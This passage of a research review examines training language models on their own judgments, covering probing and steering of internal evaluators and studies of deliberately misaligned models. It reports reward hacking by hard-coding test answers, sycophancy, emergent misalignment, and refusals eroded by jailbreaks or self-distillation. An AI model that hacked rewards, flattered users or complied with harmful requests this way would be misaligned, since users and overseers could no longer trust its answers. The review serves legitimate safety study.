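A checkable task is the strictest of these connections because it can reveal the judge's errors on each new answer, however much the policy has changed. However, K2's critic gets this correction only on tasks unlike the ones it is meant to judge.

Expert labels can cover the work that needs judging, but they are expensive and go out of date. A verifier trained on earlier proofs may miss the subtler errors in later ones. DeepSeek therefore labelled new proofs in each round, at first with experts and later without them.

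Written principles specify what the judge should look for, but a person has to notice from the model's behaviour when the judge has misread them, as Anthropic's researchers try to do. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit, and more prone to correlated errors, as it relies less on independent evidence. Character training looks the most vulnerable to these problems by that standard. However, traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness have no correct answers to check against, and a model that understands the description of a trait already has much of what it needs to judge whether an answer shows it.

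### The missing control runs

These reports show that developers use self-judgment, or judgment by closely related models, in large-scale training, and that the resulting models work well. They provide much less evidence of how much the judgments contributed. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall in user votes on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard. But Moonshot also trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of text and a large collection of verifiable tasks, and reports no comparison run without the critic. DeepSeekMath-V2's experiments also include no run without the self-assessment term.

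Bai and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. Crowdworkers judged models trained on AI harm labels to be less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. However, the models trained on AI labels started from a model already fine-tuned on revised answers, while the others started from a pretrained model. The human labels also probably rewarded evasive answers, whereas the crowdworkers in the final comparison had instructions to penalize them. The result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that the AI labels were better than the human labels.

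Outside researchers have only partly filled the gap. *Character training side effects* compares the stages of Open Character Training, a public version of Anthropic's approach. But a stronger teacher model writes the preferred answers there, so the comparison cannot show what Claude's ranking of its own answers contributes.

*RLVP* (2026) tested this more directly by comparing a critic identical to the policy with a fixed rule that detects the same violations. On tasks where every attempt failed, training with the rule worked in every run, while training with the critic had no effect, even though the critic caught every violation. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, which rules out changes to the critic during training as the cause. *RLVP* attributes the failure to false alarms, which the critic raised in about 6% of cases where nothing was wrong. If 2% of responses broke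 the rule, for instance, such a critic would penalize about three responses that followed the rule for every one that broke it.

Some violations depend on intent, which a simple rule cannot capture. For these violations, the critic helped find problems in finished responses, but training on its verdicts collapsed. Self-judgment may be usable in developers' models because they mix in verified rewards and human labels. Testing this would require training runs that their reports don't include.

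## Measurements inside the network: whether generation uses an evaluator

The evidence so far comes from what models write and the scores their answers receive. It can't show whether an evaluator influences generation, because a network's knowledge may have no effect on its output, as with Zhou's judge. Some researchers have therefore examined activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes to predict the next token. At each token, every layer receives a long list of activations, called the hidden state, and passes a modified list to the next layer.

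### Four tests

To count as steering generation, an evaluator must pass four tests:

- Reading: a probe can recover the estimate from the activations.
- Removal: taking the estimate out harms the model's writing more than taking out comparable parts of the network.
- Steering: raising or lowering the estimate changes the text in the direction one would predict.
- Shared use: the same estimate is at work when the model judges a response and when it writes one.

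The reading test is the easiest to run, but passing it is only weak evidence of passing the others. Suppose two activations, a and b, both rise when the model drops a carry in 17 × 24, but later layers use only a. A probe trained on both may put all its weight on b, which predicts the error just as well. The probe would then detect every error, even though deleting or changing b would not change the text. This can happen because a probe is trained only to predict the error, regardless of how later layers use the activations.

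The removal and steering tests can also miss a real evaluator. If the network computes the same estimate in two places, removing one copy may not hurt performance.

### What a probe can pick up

A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high AUROC can reflect only the difficulty of the questions, as with the pooled confidence scores in the section on long training runs. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy then has an AUROC of 0.81.

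*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe on a model's hidden states with the log-probabilities of the tokens the model generated. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. It answered logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used the first 48 tokens of each response, and only responses that had not yet stated an answer were included. Its AUROC was 0.758, while the log-probabilities of the same tokens gave 0.515.

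Most of that advantage disappeared on a second set of 1,164 questions, when Kirin gave the baseline simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of proof steps. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

Comparing two responses to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so its score depended at least partly on the response in progress. But a simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the pairs. Both may have been detecting how soon a response would state its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response stated its answer first, and 52% otherwise. On the GSM8K word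 problems, it was right in only 53% of pairs.

Software outside the model can still use such a probe after the model has written its response. When a program accepted only the 70% of responses that a probe on the full reasoning scored highest, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when it used features such as length and token probabilities instead.

### Removing value neurons

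The most striking removal result comes from Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They first trained a probe to predict, at every token, the chance that the model would end with a correct answer. Reinforcement learning calls this chance the value of the current state. Write Vₜ for the prediction after t tokens, r for the final result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and γ for a discount factor just below 1. Training minimised the sum of the squares of

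δₜ = γ · Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁ during the response, and δ = r − V at its end.

Each prediction therefore had to agree with the next one, and the last had to agree with the result.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the size of the probe's weights on them and discarded those with the smallest weights. The predictions hardly got worse even with 99% of the coordinates removed. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons, although each is a single position in the hidden state and not a separate unit. The result shows that a few coordinates are enough to make the prediction, but the other 99% may also contain the information.

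The prediction is only modestly accurate before the model has written anything. Its average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a prediction from question length. At the end of a response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, about the level that difficulty alone produced in the example above.

For the removal test, Xu and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with verifiable rewards. The intact model scored 75.2% on MATH-500. They set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time, and did the same with other groups of coordinates of equal size:

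| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The next-token neurons come from the same selection procedure, applied to a probe that predicts the next token. Removing them did no harm, so the procedure doesn't automatically find coordinates the network needs. Wanda is an existing method for pruning networks, and removing the coordinates it ranked highest did more damage than the other controls.

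The effect is clearly large enough to pass the removal test, but it is less clear that the experiment removed an estimate of success. Some coordinates of a hidden state have very large activations whatever the text. Suppose one of them is always close to 50 and moves by 1 as the chance of success changes. Setting it to zero moves it about 50 times as far as that, so the later layers receive input unlike any in training. Replacing the coordinate with its average value would remove the estimate without such a large shift.

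Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and list two possible confounds: value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have large activations, and a probe trained on different responses might select different neurons. They also credit Nell Watson with an independent, pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

The layer 2 experiment compared value neurons with four groups of coordinates that earlier work had singled out as unusual, mostly for their size or influence. Removing one of these groups, the rogue dimensions, lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 9.4 points. Removing any of the other three lowered it by at most 2 points, while removing value neurons lowered it by 38.2. Large activations therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole effect in layer 2. The same comparison would be more useful in layer 5, where removing value neurons reduced accuracy to 1.2%. A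 model that had lost only the ability to evaluate its own progress should still solve many easy problems, so a score near zero suggests wider damage. Reading the damaged model's outputs would help distinguish wider damage from a loss of self-evaluation alone.

#### Factual recall

Xu and colleagues again removed value neurons in layer 2, this time to test whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It changed much less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions. They take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

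Response length could also explain why the damage hurts reasoning more than recall. If the damage gave every token a 0.2% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a five-token factual answer would avoid such an error 99% of the time, but a 500-token solution would do so only 37% of the time. Any small, general fault would therefore produce the same contrast. Testing the damaged model on long outputs that need no reasoning, such as copied passages, would distinguish the two explanations.

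### Raising and lowering an estimate

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran many more steering experiments, using a much smaller model with 3 million parameters. They trained it from scratch to imitate written searches, without any reward. The task, ChainSearch, is a version of Countdown in which the model writes out each calculation and can write BACK to return to an earlier position. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3 and 10 and the target is 32, starting with 2 × 3 leads to a dead end, while starting with 3 × 10 leaves 30 and 2, which add up to the target. The actual puzzles have six numbers, and the trained model solved 71% of them.

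A program can label every position in such a search by whether the target is still reachable from it. (The paper's example of a dead end is mistaken, since 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 can still make 425 as 450 − 50/(3 − 10/10). A similar error in the labels would affect the reachability results but not those for final answers.) Probes could predict both reachability and whether the final answer was correct. For final answers, the AUROC rose during the search to about 0.94 at the end, which is not surprising because the text usually shows by then whether the search has reached its target.

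To steer the model, they added a fixed list of numbers v, called a direction, to its activations h:

h′ = h + β · v

where β sets the strength. They obtained directions in three ways: from a probe's weights, from the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect searches, and by directly optimising v to make a valid final answer more likely. No direction reliably improved the model. Among the tests on attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, the best result on 256 puzzles was five answers corrected and three spoiled. Another setting corrected three and spoiled seven, and steering at more points in the search mostly spoiled more. Tests of this size could miss a gain of two or three percentage points, but not a large one.

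Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in the looped model, with no more success. One used reinforcement learning to train a small added component that produced the direction. It raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. Steering did change the text, with effects lasting about 32 tokens, so the method itself was working. Kirin guesses that nothing in the model's training had connected these directions to success. The evaluations were small, and Kirin cites a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which steering along a whole path of hidden states did help on long problems.

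#### What an evaluator would predict

If a model uses an evaluator, raising its estimate of correctness should make it backtrack less, hedge less and settle on an answer sooner, and lowering the estimate should do the opposite. Accuracy could rise or fall, so raising the estimate shouldn't be expected to produce more correct answers. A fixed direction is the same for every puzzle, so it cannot specify a move such as multiplying 3 by 10 instead of 2 by 3. It can improve accuracy only if the network has already computed the better move but isn't using it.

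Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how long the searches were and how often the model wrote BACK, but found no common pattern of better reasoning. The test for an evaluator is whether BACK became rarer as the estimate rose and more frequent as it fell. Their experiments are strong evidence against a simple control for correctness in this model, but weaker evidence against an evaluator.

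Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction of this kind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Their direction was the difference between the model's average activations when it strongly favoured answering and when it favoured answering only slightly. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the direction would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

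| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 14 | 43 |

Raising confidence made the model answer more often without making it better informed, as one would expect of an evaluator.

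The direction came from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it might encode "choose option 5" instead of "I am unsure", which makes the result less decisive. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect passed through a shift of confidence from abstaining to the other options. But they measure that shift in the options' output probabilities, and the model picks the most probable option, so the measure is almost the same as the decision.

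Their behavioural results are harder to explain in this way. They first measured GPT-4o's confidence without letting it abstain, then asked the same questions again and allowed it to. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. In another experiment, the researchers instructed models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. Gemma largely did not follow that instruction at first, and the researchers had to choose the best of 20 rewordings. Whether confidence affects a model's behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on the prompt.

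#### Whether the results conflict

The results on value neurons and correctness directions could both hold in the same network, though they seem to point to opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues removed coordinates, whereas Nwadike and colleagues added directions and looked for better answers. A network may depend on an estimate of success and still give no better answers when that estimate is pushed up. It may also depend on coordinates that have nothing to do with success. The models differ too: one is more than two thousand times the size of the other, and only the larger one had any reinforcement learning.

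The results would conflict only if they came from the same test on the same model. Xu and colleagues leave steering with value neurons to future work. If raising these neurons' activations made the model stop checking its work and lowering them made it check more, the case for an evaluator would be much stronger. If both changes only garbled the text, the effect of removing the neurons would probably reflect general damage to the model.

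The steering results are easier to reconcile. Steering made one model more willing to answer, but attempts to make models more correct failed. Deciding whether to abstain takes a single token, and a model could use confidence for that decision without using it to direct a long piece of reasoning.

### Judging and writing

The shared-use test is the most relevant of the four for self-reward training, because an estimate the model makes only when grading could shape the training data without affecting how the model writes.

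Kumaran and colleagues have some evidence of a connection. In a separate pass, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence from "no chance" to "almost certain". In all four models they analysed, this rating helped to predict abstention even after they accounted for the output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also decoded activations from just before the answer and concluded that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. A state that feeds both a rating and a decision is close to what the test requires, but this part of the evidence is correlational.

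*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it or retrieves a result it computed earlier. The researchers steered activations at a position before the request, where nothing can depend on the question to come because a language model cannot look ahead. The evidence favoured retrieval, which means the model had evaluated its answer before being asked to. However, steering at the first token of the answer had no effect on the confidence rating. An estimate that forms only after the answer is complete cannot have guided the writing of that answer, though it could affect what the model writes next.

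Other results suggest that judging and writing draw on different information. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, while a program chose which one to keep. Average accuracy on MATH-500 was 66.1% when the program chose at random, 67.3% when it used the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct, and 72.3% when it used a probe trained on the model's activations to detect sudden rises and falls in the chance of success. Xu and colleagues call the coordinates this probe relies on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. The activations seem to have contained information missing from the models' explicit judgments, although the probe had the advantage of training on known answers.

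Kirin found a similar mismatch in the looped model. A probe trained to rank finished answers from public datasets did well on other answers from those datasets. When Kirin used it to predict which of the model's own answers were correct, its AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing. This test used only 16 questions, so the result is weak evidence at most.

A more direct test would be to extract a direction from a model's activations while it grades responses, then add that direction to its activations while it writes. If grading and writing use the same evaluator, a direction that lowers the grades should also make the model check its work more and commit to an answer later.

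### What training changes

Several of these studies also compare a network before and after training, and they mostly find that the information could already be read before training. Xu and colleagues looked for value neurons in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and in two versions trained with verifiable rewards. Their overlap measure implies that the base model and the SimpleRL-Zoo version shared about 44% of their top 1% of value neurons, compared with 1% by chance. The two trained versions shared about 38%. In the looped model, Kirin's ranking probes also worked on versions from before its last stage of reinforcement learning, scoring less than three percentage points below probes trained on those versions.

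*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* comes closest to testing what a reward does to an evaluator. The researchers trained several models in a maze made of neutral symbols, with rewards for reaching some squares and punishments for others. They then extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished ones from the trained models, and the two were nearly opposite. Steering towards punishment on tasks unrelated to the maze made models refuse, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The same directions had these effects in models that had never seen the maze, and most of the effects remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning.

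The researchers interpret the axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and conclude that reinforcement learning uses the axis rather than creating it. The steering effects are the kind an evaluator would produce, and they appear in ordinary text as well as in a choice among five options. But the punishment direction also resembles negative emotion concepts, so steering along it may simply make the text gloomy, and gloomy text often contains doubt and refusal. Even if the axis does estimate success, that estimate would not by itself be a goal.

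#### Training a model to express confidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined networks before and after training that rewards well-founded confidence. In one design, the model ends its response by stating a probability p that its answer is correct. The reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance q of being correct, the average reward is

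q · (2p − p²) − (1 − q) · p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p = q. Unlike the self-assessment term in DeepSeekMath-V2, this reward therefore favours stating the actual chance of success.

Training reduced the average mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. Guo and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after training, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when their geometry is identical. The similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer. They conclude that the training sharpened a confidence structure the model already had.

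In the other design, the model writes a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seems unreliable. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. This time the hidden states in the late layers changed considerably, although the weights changed by similar amounts in similar places in both designs. Marking unreliable steps during reasoning seems to require a new internal state that reporting confidence at the end does not.

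This comparison is a reason for caution in studying self-reward, because a model's reports about itself can improve greatly while its representations barely change. However, the similarity measure mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a change in an important direction where they vary little. Guo and colleagues also applied it at the tokens where the model states its confidence or writes the marker, so their results reveal little about the reasoning before those tokens.

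#### Which models had outside rewards

| Study | Model | Training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, removal test | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | Outside: known answers |
| Guo and colleagues | A language model trained to express confidence | Reinforcement learning | Outside: known answers |
| Functional welfare axis | Several language models | Reinforcement learning | Outside: the maze |
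| Nwadike and colleagues | 3-million-parameter model | Imitation of written searches | No reward |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT | Reinforcement learning as the last stage | Not specified |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Released instruction-tuned model | No training in the study |

None of these experiments tests self-reward training. The reward in the study by Guo and colleagues depends on the model's stated confidence, but an answer key determines whether high confidence raises the reward. Certainty rewards don't use an answer key, so they may affect an internal estimate quite differently.

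### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that runs these tests before and after self-reward training. The known effects are on the model's output. In runs by Lu and colleagues, for example, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy fell to zero. The hidden states of such a model might still distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when its token probabilities no longer do.

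A suitable experiment would train copies of one model for the same number of updates with different rewards: self-certainty, a majority vote, the model's own grades, an answer key and random numbers. The random run is necessary because any training changes the activations. Researchers would test each copy before training, when its accuracy peaks and after any collapse. OLMo would be a better choice than Qwen because its training data is public.

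For the reading test, every version should process the same stored responses, with both correct and wrong responses to each question, because a collapsed model's own responses would provide few such pairs. Estimating a success rate near 70% to within five points takes at least 320 independent pairs. Kirin used 73, which left an uncertainty of about ten points either way. The researchers should also apply both the original probe and a newly trained one to each version. If only the original probe fails, the model probably still contains the estimate in a different form.

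The removal test should replace each coordinate with its average value and compare the effect with that of replacing other coordinates whose activations are equally large. It should also be run on long texts that need no reasoning.

Before steering, the researchers should write down how they expect backtracking, hedging and the timing of answers to change. They should also compare each direction's effects with those of random directions of the same size. Certainty rewards already discourage hedging, so a trained model may have little left to reduce, in which case lowering the estimate would be more informative than raising it. To test whether grading and writing use the same direction, the researchers would apply the direction found during grading while the model writes, and vice versa.

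If self-reward builds or strengthens an evaluator, the effects of removing or steering it should grow more during training with self-generated rewards than with random ones. Similar effects in every version of the model would mean the evaluator came from earlier training. The effects could also shrink as the reward rises, because training on majority-vote rewards can weaken an internal check that catches mistakes.

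## Experiments on models that already misbehave

Rewards for confidence or agreement mostly strengthen what a model already tends to do, which could be a problem if the model has bad habits. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. They started from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave each copy one of four faults:

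- Reward hacking: the training examples showed tricks such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.
- Emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training leads to broad bad behaviour: the examples gave risky financial advice, and the models then gave harmful answers on other subjects too.
- Spurious correlation: in the restaurant reviews used for training, the word "ambiance" always went with a positive rating, so the models learned to rely on it.
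- Sycophancy: in about 20 arithmetic problems, the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers as well.

Each model then answered new prompts, and one of seven methods turned its answers into training data without human labels. Two of these methods resemble self-reward training. In the confidence method, the model writes three answers to each prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In the self-scoring method, the model writes one answer and grades it from 0 to 5, and the program puts the grade in front of the answer. Both methods then train the model to reproduce the resulting text.

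Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25%, and reliance on the spurious correlation fell in 50%, the rate expected by chance.

The reward-hacking figure depends heavily on two methods that have little to do with self-reward. Both train a model to treat a leading prompt like a neutral one, by matching either its outputs or its activations across the two prompts. These two methods reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs, while the other five reduced it in 72 of 135 (53%).

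### Results for confidence and self-scoring

The table covers the five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each entry gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, followed by the share of runs in which the rate fell. Each entry for the two methods is based on about 25 runs, while the control had 20 runs on four of the models. The control trained each model on one answer per prompt, generated by picking the most likely token at every step, with no scoring or selection.

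| Fault | Rate before (%) | Confidence | Self-scoring | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −2.8 (44%) | −1.5 (40%) | −7.1 (70%) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | 0.0 (45%) | −1.9 (68%) | −0.8 (80%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | +2.2 (28%) | −2.7 (60%) | +1.2 (40%) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +4.2 (12%) | +6.0 (24%) | −0.7 (30%) |

Neither method reduced reward hacking much, and both reduced it less than the control did. The confidence method rarely reduced sycophancy, and this is the only one of the eight results for the two methods that stays statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 14 points for sycophancy.

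The average rise in sycophancy may come mostly from one model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the five methods that generate training text, but by only about 4 points across all five models, so the other four must have averaged close to zero. The instruction-tuned version of that model changed by −0.2 points, and Africa and Mani infer that training on human feedback protects against the effect. But Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were apparently base models too, and their sycophancy can't have risen much on average either.

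The two 70-billion-parameter models behaved differently from the smaller ones. Reward hacking rose in all 10 of their runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all 10, by 22 points. Results from smaller models may therefore not hold for larger ones.

### When choosing the best-scored answer makes things worse

Africa and Mani also prove a condition under which choosing answers by score can raise misbehaviour but not lower it. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is bad. If η never falls as the score rises, the highest-scored of k independent answers is at least as likely to be bad as a single random answer, and a larger k can only increase that chance or leave it the same. If η never rises with the score, choosing the highest-scored answer can only reduce the chance of a bad answer or leave it the same, and so can increasing k.

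Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. The best-scored of three answers has a low score only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, so the chance that it is sycophantic is

⅞ · 0.6 + ⅛ · 0.2 = 0.55

With more answers to choose from, the figure approaches 0.6 but can't exceed it in a single round. If the 60% and the 20% were swapped, the best of three would be sycophantic only 25% of the time.

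The proof applies to log-probabilities, written grades and scores from an outside reward model, but not to the self-scoring results in the table, because that method generates only one answer per prompt and so has nothing to choose between.

When Africa and Mani measured η, it varied by less than 10 points in most cases. Choosing among answers therefore can't explain their largest effects, such as the average drop of 27.7 points in reward hacking for a method that picks among answers from three different decoding procedures. But variation this small could still account for the 4-point rise in sycophancy under the confidence method.

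### Training on the model's own text

Most of the effects seem to come simply from training on text the model wrote itself, rather than from selecting among its answers. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence method cut reward hacking by 17.1% with one answer per prompt, which left nothing to select. The cut was 19.5% with four answers and 9.8% with sixteen. A version of self-scoring that chooses between answers cut it by 22.0% with one answer and not at all with eight.

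The source of the training answers also mattered. Replacing half of them with answers from another 8-billion-parameter Llama increased the reduction to 39.0%, while using answers from the 70-billion-parameter version lowered it to 2.4%. These are presumably relative changes, since the starting rate was only 22.8%. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is the difference between the text a model trains on and the text it would normally write.

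The confidence method favours likely tokens when it samples. For example, a token with a probability of 60%, against a single alternative, comes up about 64% of the time. Training on exact samples of a model's own text should change nothing on average, but this method involves some sharpening even in a run without any choosing. The control involves more sharpening because it always takes the most likely token.

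Sycophancy looks like an exception, because it stayed about level in the control. On the same models and random seeds, sycophancy ended 6.7 points higher with the confidence method than in the control (p = 0.06), and the difference for self-scoring was less certain. The control also sampled its answers differently, so the way answers were chosen may not be the cause of these differences. When an outside reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, so the effect isn't specific to a model's own scores.

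Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because agreeing with the user is one simple, stable strategy, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. Answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models did differ about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts, but the latter were all the same kind of arithmetic problem, which would make the answers more uniform anyway.

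As a side effect of the training, the models became more compliant with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and 489 of 494 runs got worse. The paper doesn't report StrongREJECT scores for the control, so any further fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

The study has two main limits as evidence about self-reward. First, brief fine-tuning installed the faults, so they may be easier to change than dispositions a model acquires over its whole training. Second, the self-scoring method was supervised training on score-tagged text, not reinforcement learning. The model learned to reproduce answers tagged 1 as faithfully as answers tagged 5, so the training did not reward high scores. The confidence method is closer to self-reward, but it amounts to a single round of picking the best of three.

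### Refusals under a certainty reward

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used an actual certainty reward, training four instruction-tuned models with GRPO to produce low token entropy. These models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and their refusals had lower entropy than their harmful answers (0.48 per token against 1.16 for Llama-3.1-8B), so rewarding low entropy should make refusals more common. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that two of the models resisted after training on 15,000 unlabelled prompts.

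| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Random | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| High entropy | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Low entropy | 99.1 | 98.7 |

The controls are convincing here, since random rewards did almost nothing and the reversed reward had the opposite effect. However, if training continues for too long, the models begin to refuse some harmless mathematics questions. With a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, resistance reached 99.7%, but the score on a general reasoning test fell by 5.6 points.

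Shen and colleagues describe the low entropy of refusals as a sign that models "know" when to refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals use a few stock phrases, which are easy to predict. The reward would strengthen those phrases even if no part of the network estimated how harmful an answer was.

### Refusals under a majority vote

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small instruction-tuned models with TTRL, the majority-vote method, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. Training only on AMC mathematics problems changed the success rate by at most 6 percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons, and lowered it from 35% to 5% in the other.

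Mixing jailbreak prompts into the training data had a larger effect. The jailbreak success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, but in one of the other two it rose from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the vote reinforces whichever behaviour dominates at the start, but this does not fit one of their own results. Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 74% of one set of jailbreaks before training and with none afterwards.

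The vote-counting method described in the paper explains this case better. The program takes the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful responses end in many different ways, so refusals can win the vote even when they make up only a quarter of the responses.

Harmless prompts could also weaken refusals. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts to the mathematics problems, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by 2 to 16 points across all five models. They suggest that the vote rewarded following instructions in general. Adding either harmless prompts or jailbreaks also reduced the gain in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B reached 31.5% on AMC after training on mathematics alone, but 18.1% with one set of jailbreaks mixed in.

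Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tracked two Qwen2.5-7B models over 200 steps of training on coding tasks the models had written themselves. Safety declined fairly steadily in both. But they did not do a comparison run on tasks from another source, so training on code in general could have caused the decline.

### How a misaligned model judges itself

A self-judgment reward would entrench misbehaviour if a model graded its bad answers higher than its good ones. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad examples and found two opposite patterns.

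After training on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice, the model almost always picked a description of a misaligned AI system as the closer match to itself. When it was shown one of its harmful answers beside an alternative, it chose its own as the more likely one 88–99% of the time. After training on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice, it always picked the description of an aligned system, although it gave many harmful answers. The version trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful.

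Rewarding answers that the model considers typical of itself would probably make the first group more harmful and the second group less so. When grading harmfulness, however, every version rated its harmful answers too low and its harmless ones too high, which narrows the difference between the two ratings without necessarily reversing it. Weckauff and colleagues did not train on any of these judgments, so the effect on behaviour is a prediction.

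*SIGMA* (2026) trains a model using its own safety judgments as the reward, and reports improvements that extend to situations unlike those in training. The method starts from a written specification of how the model should behave. According to the paper's analyses, success depends on high-quality rubrics and a specification that balances harmlessness with helpfulness. The result therefore supports self-judgment against a good written standard, and a misaligned model without one might do much worse.

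### Drift without a reward

Safety behaviour can also drift when a model trains on its own output without any score. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) added a short remark to a prompt and trained the model to respond the same way without the remark. They repeated this with the new model after every update. For training prompts, they used 20 harmful requests, all of which the starting models refused or answered safely.

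The remark "Excellent" raised compliance with a separate set of harmful requests from 26% to 94% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B. "I like Owls" also caused large increases, but the control remark, "Do not help with my request", did not. These figures are averages over three runs. They are close to worst cases because Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the training stage with the highest harmfulness on validation questions. The effect grew with model size, from a slight improvement in safety at 0.6 billion parameters to a 64-point rise in compliance at 32 billion.

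Without any remark, the model would learn to match itself exactly, so the training would change nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the remark slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that repeated training amplifies the shift. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the trained model differed most from the original in the opening tokens of its answers, where refusals usually begin.

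## Arguments about whether this training gives a model goals

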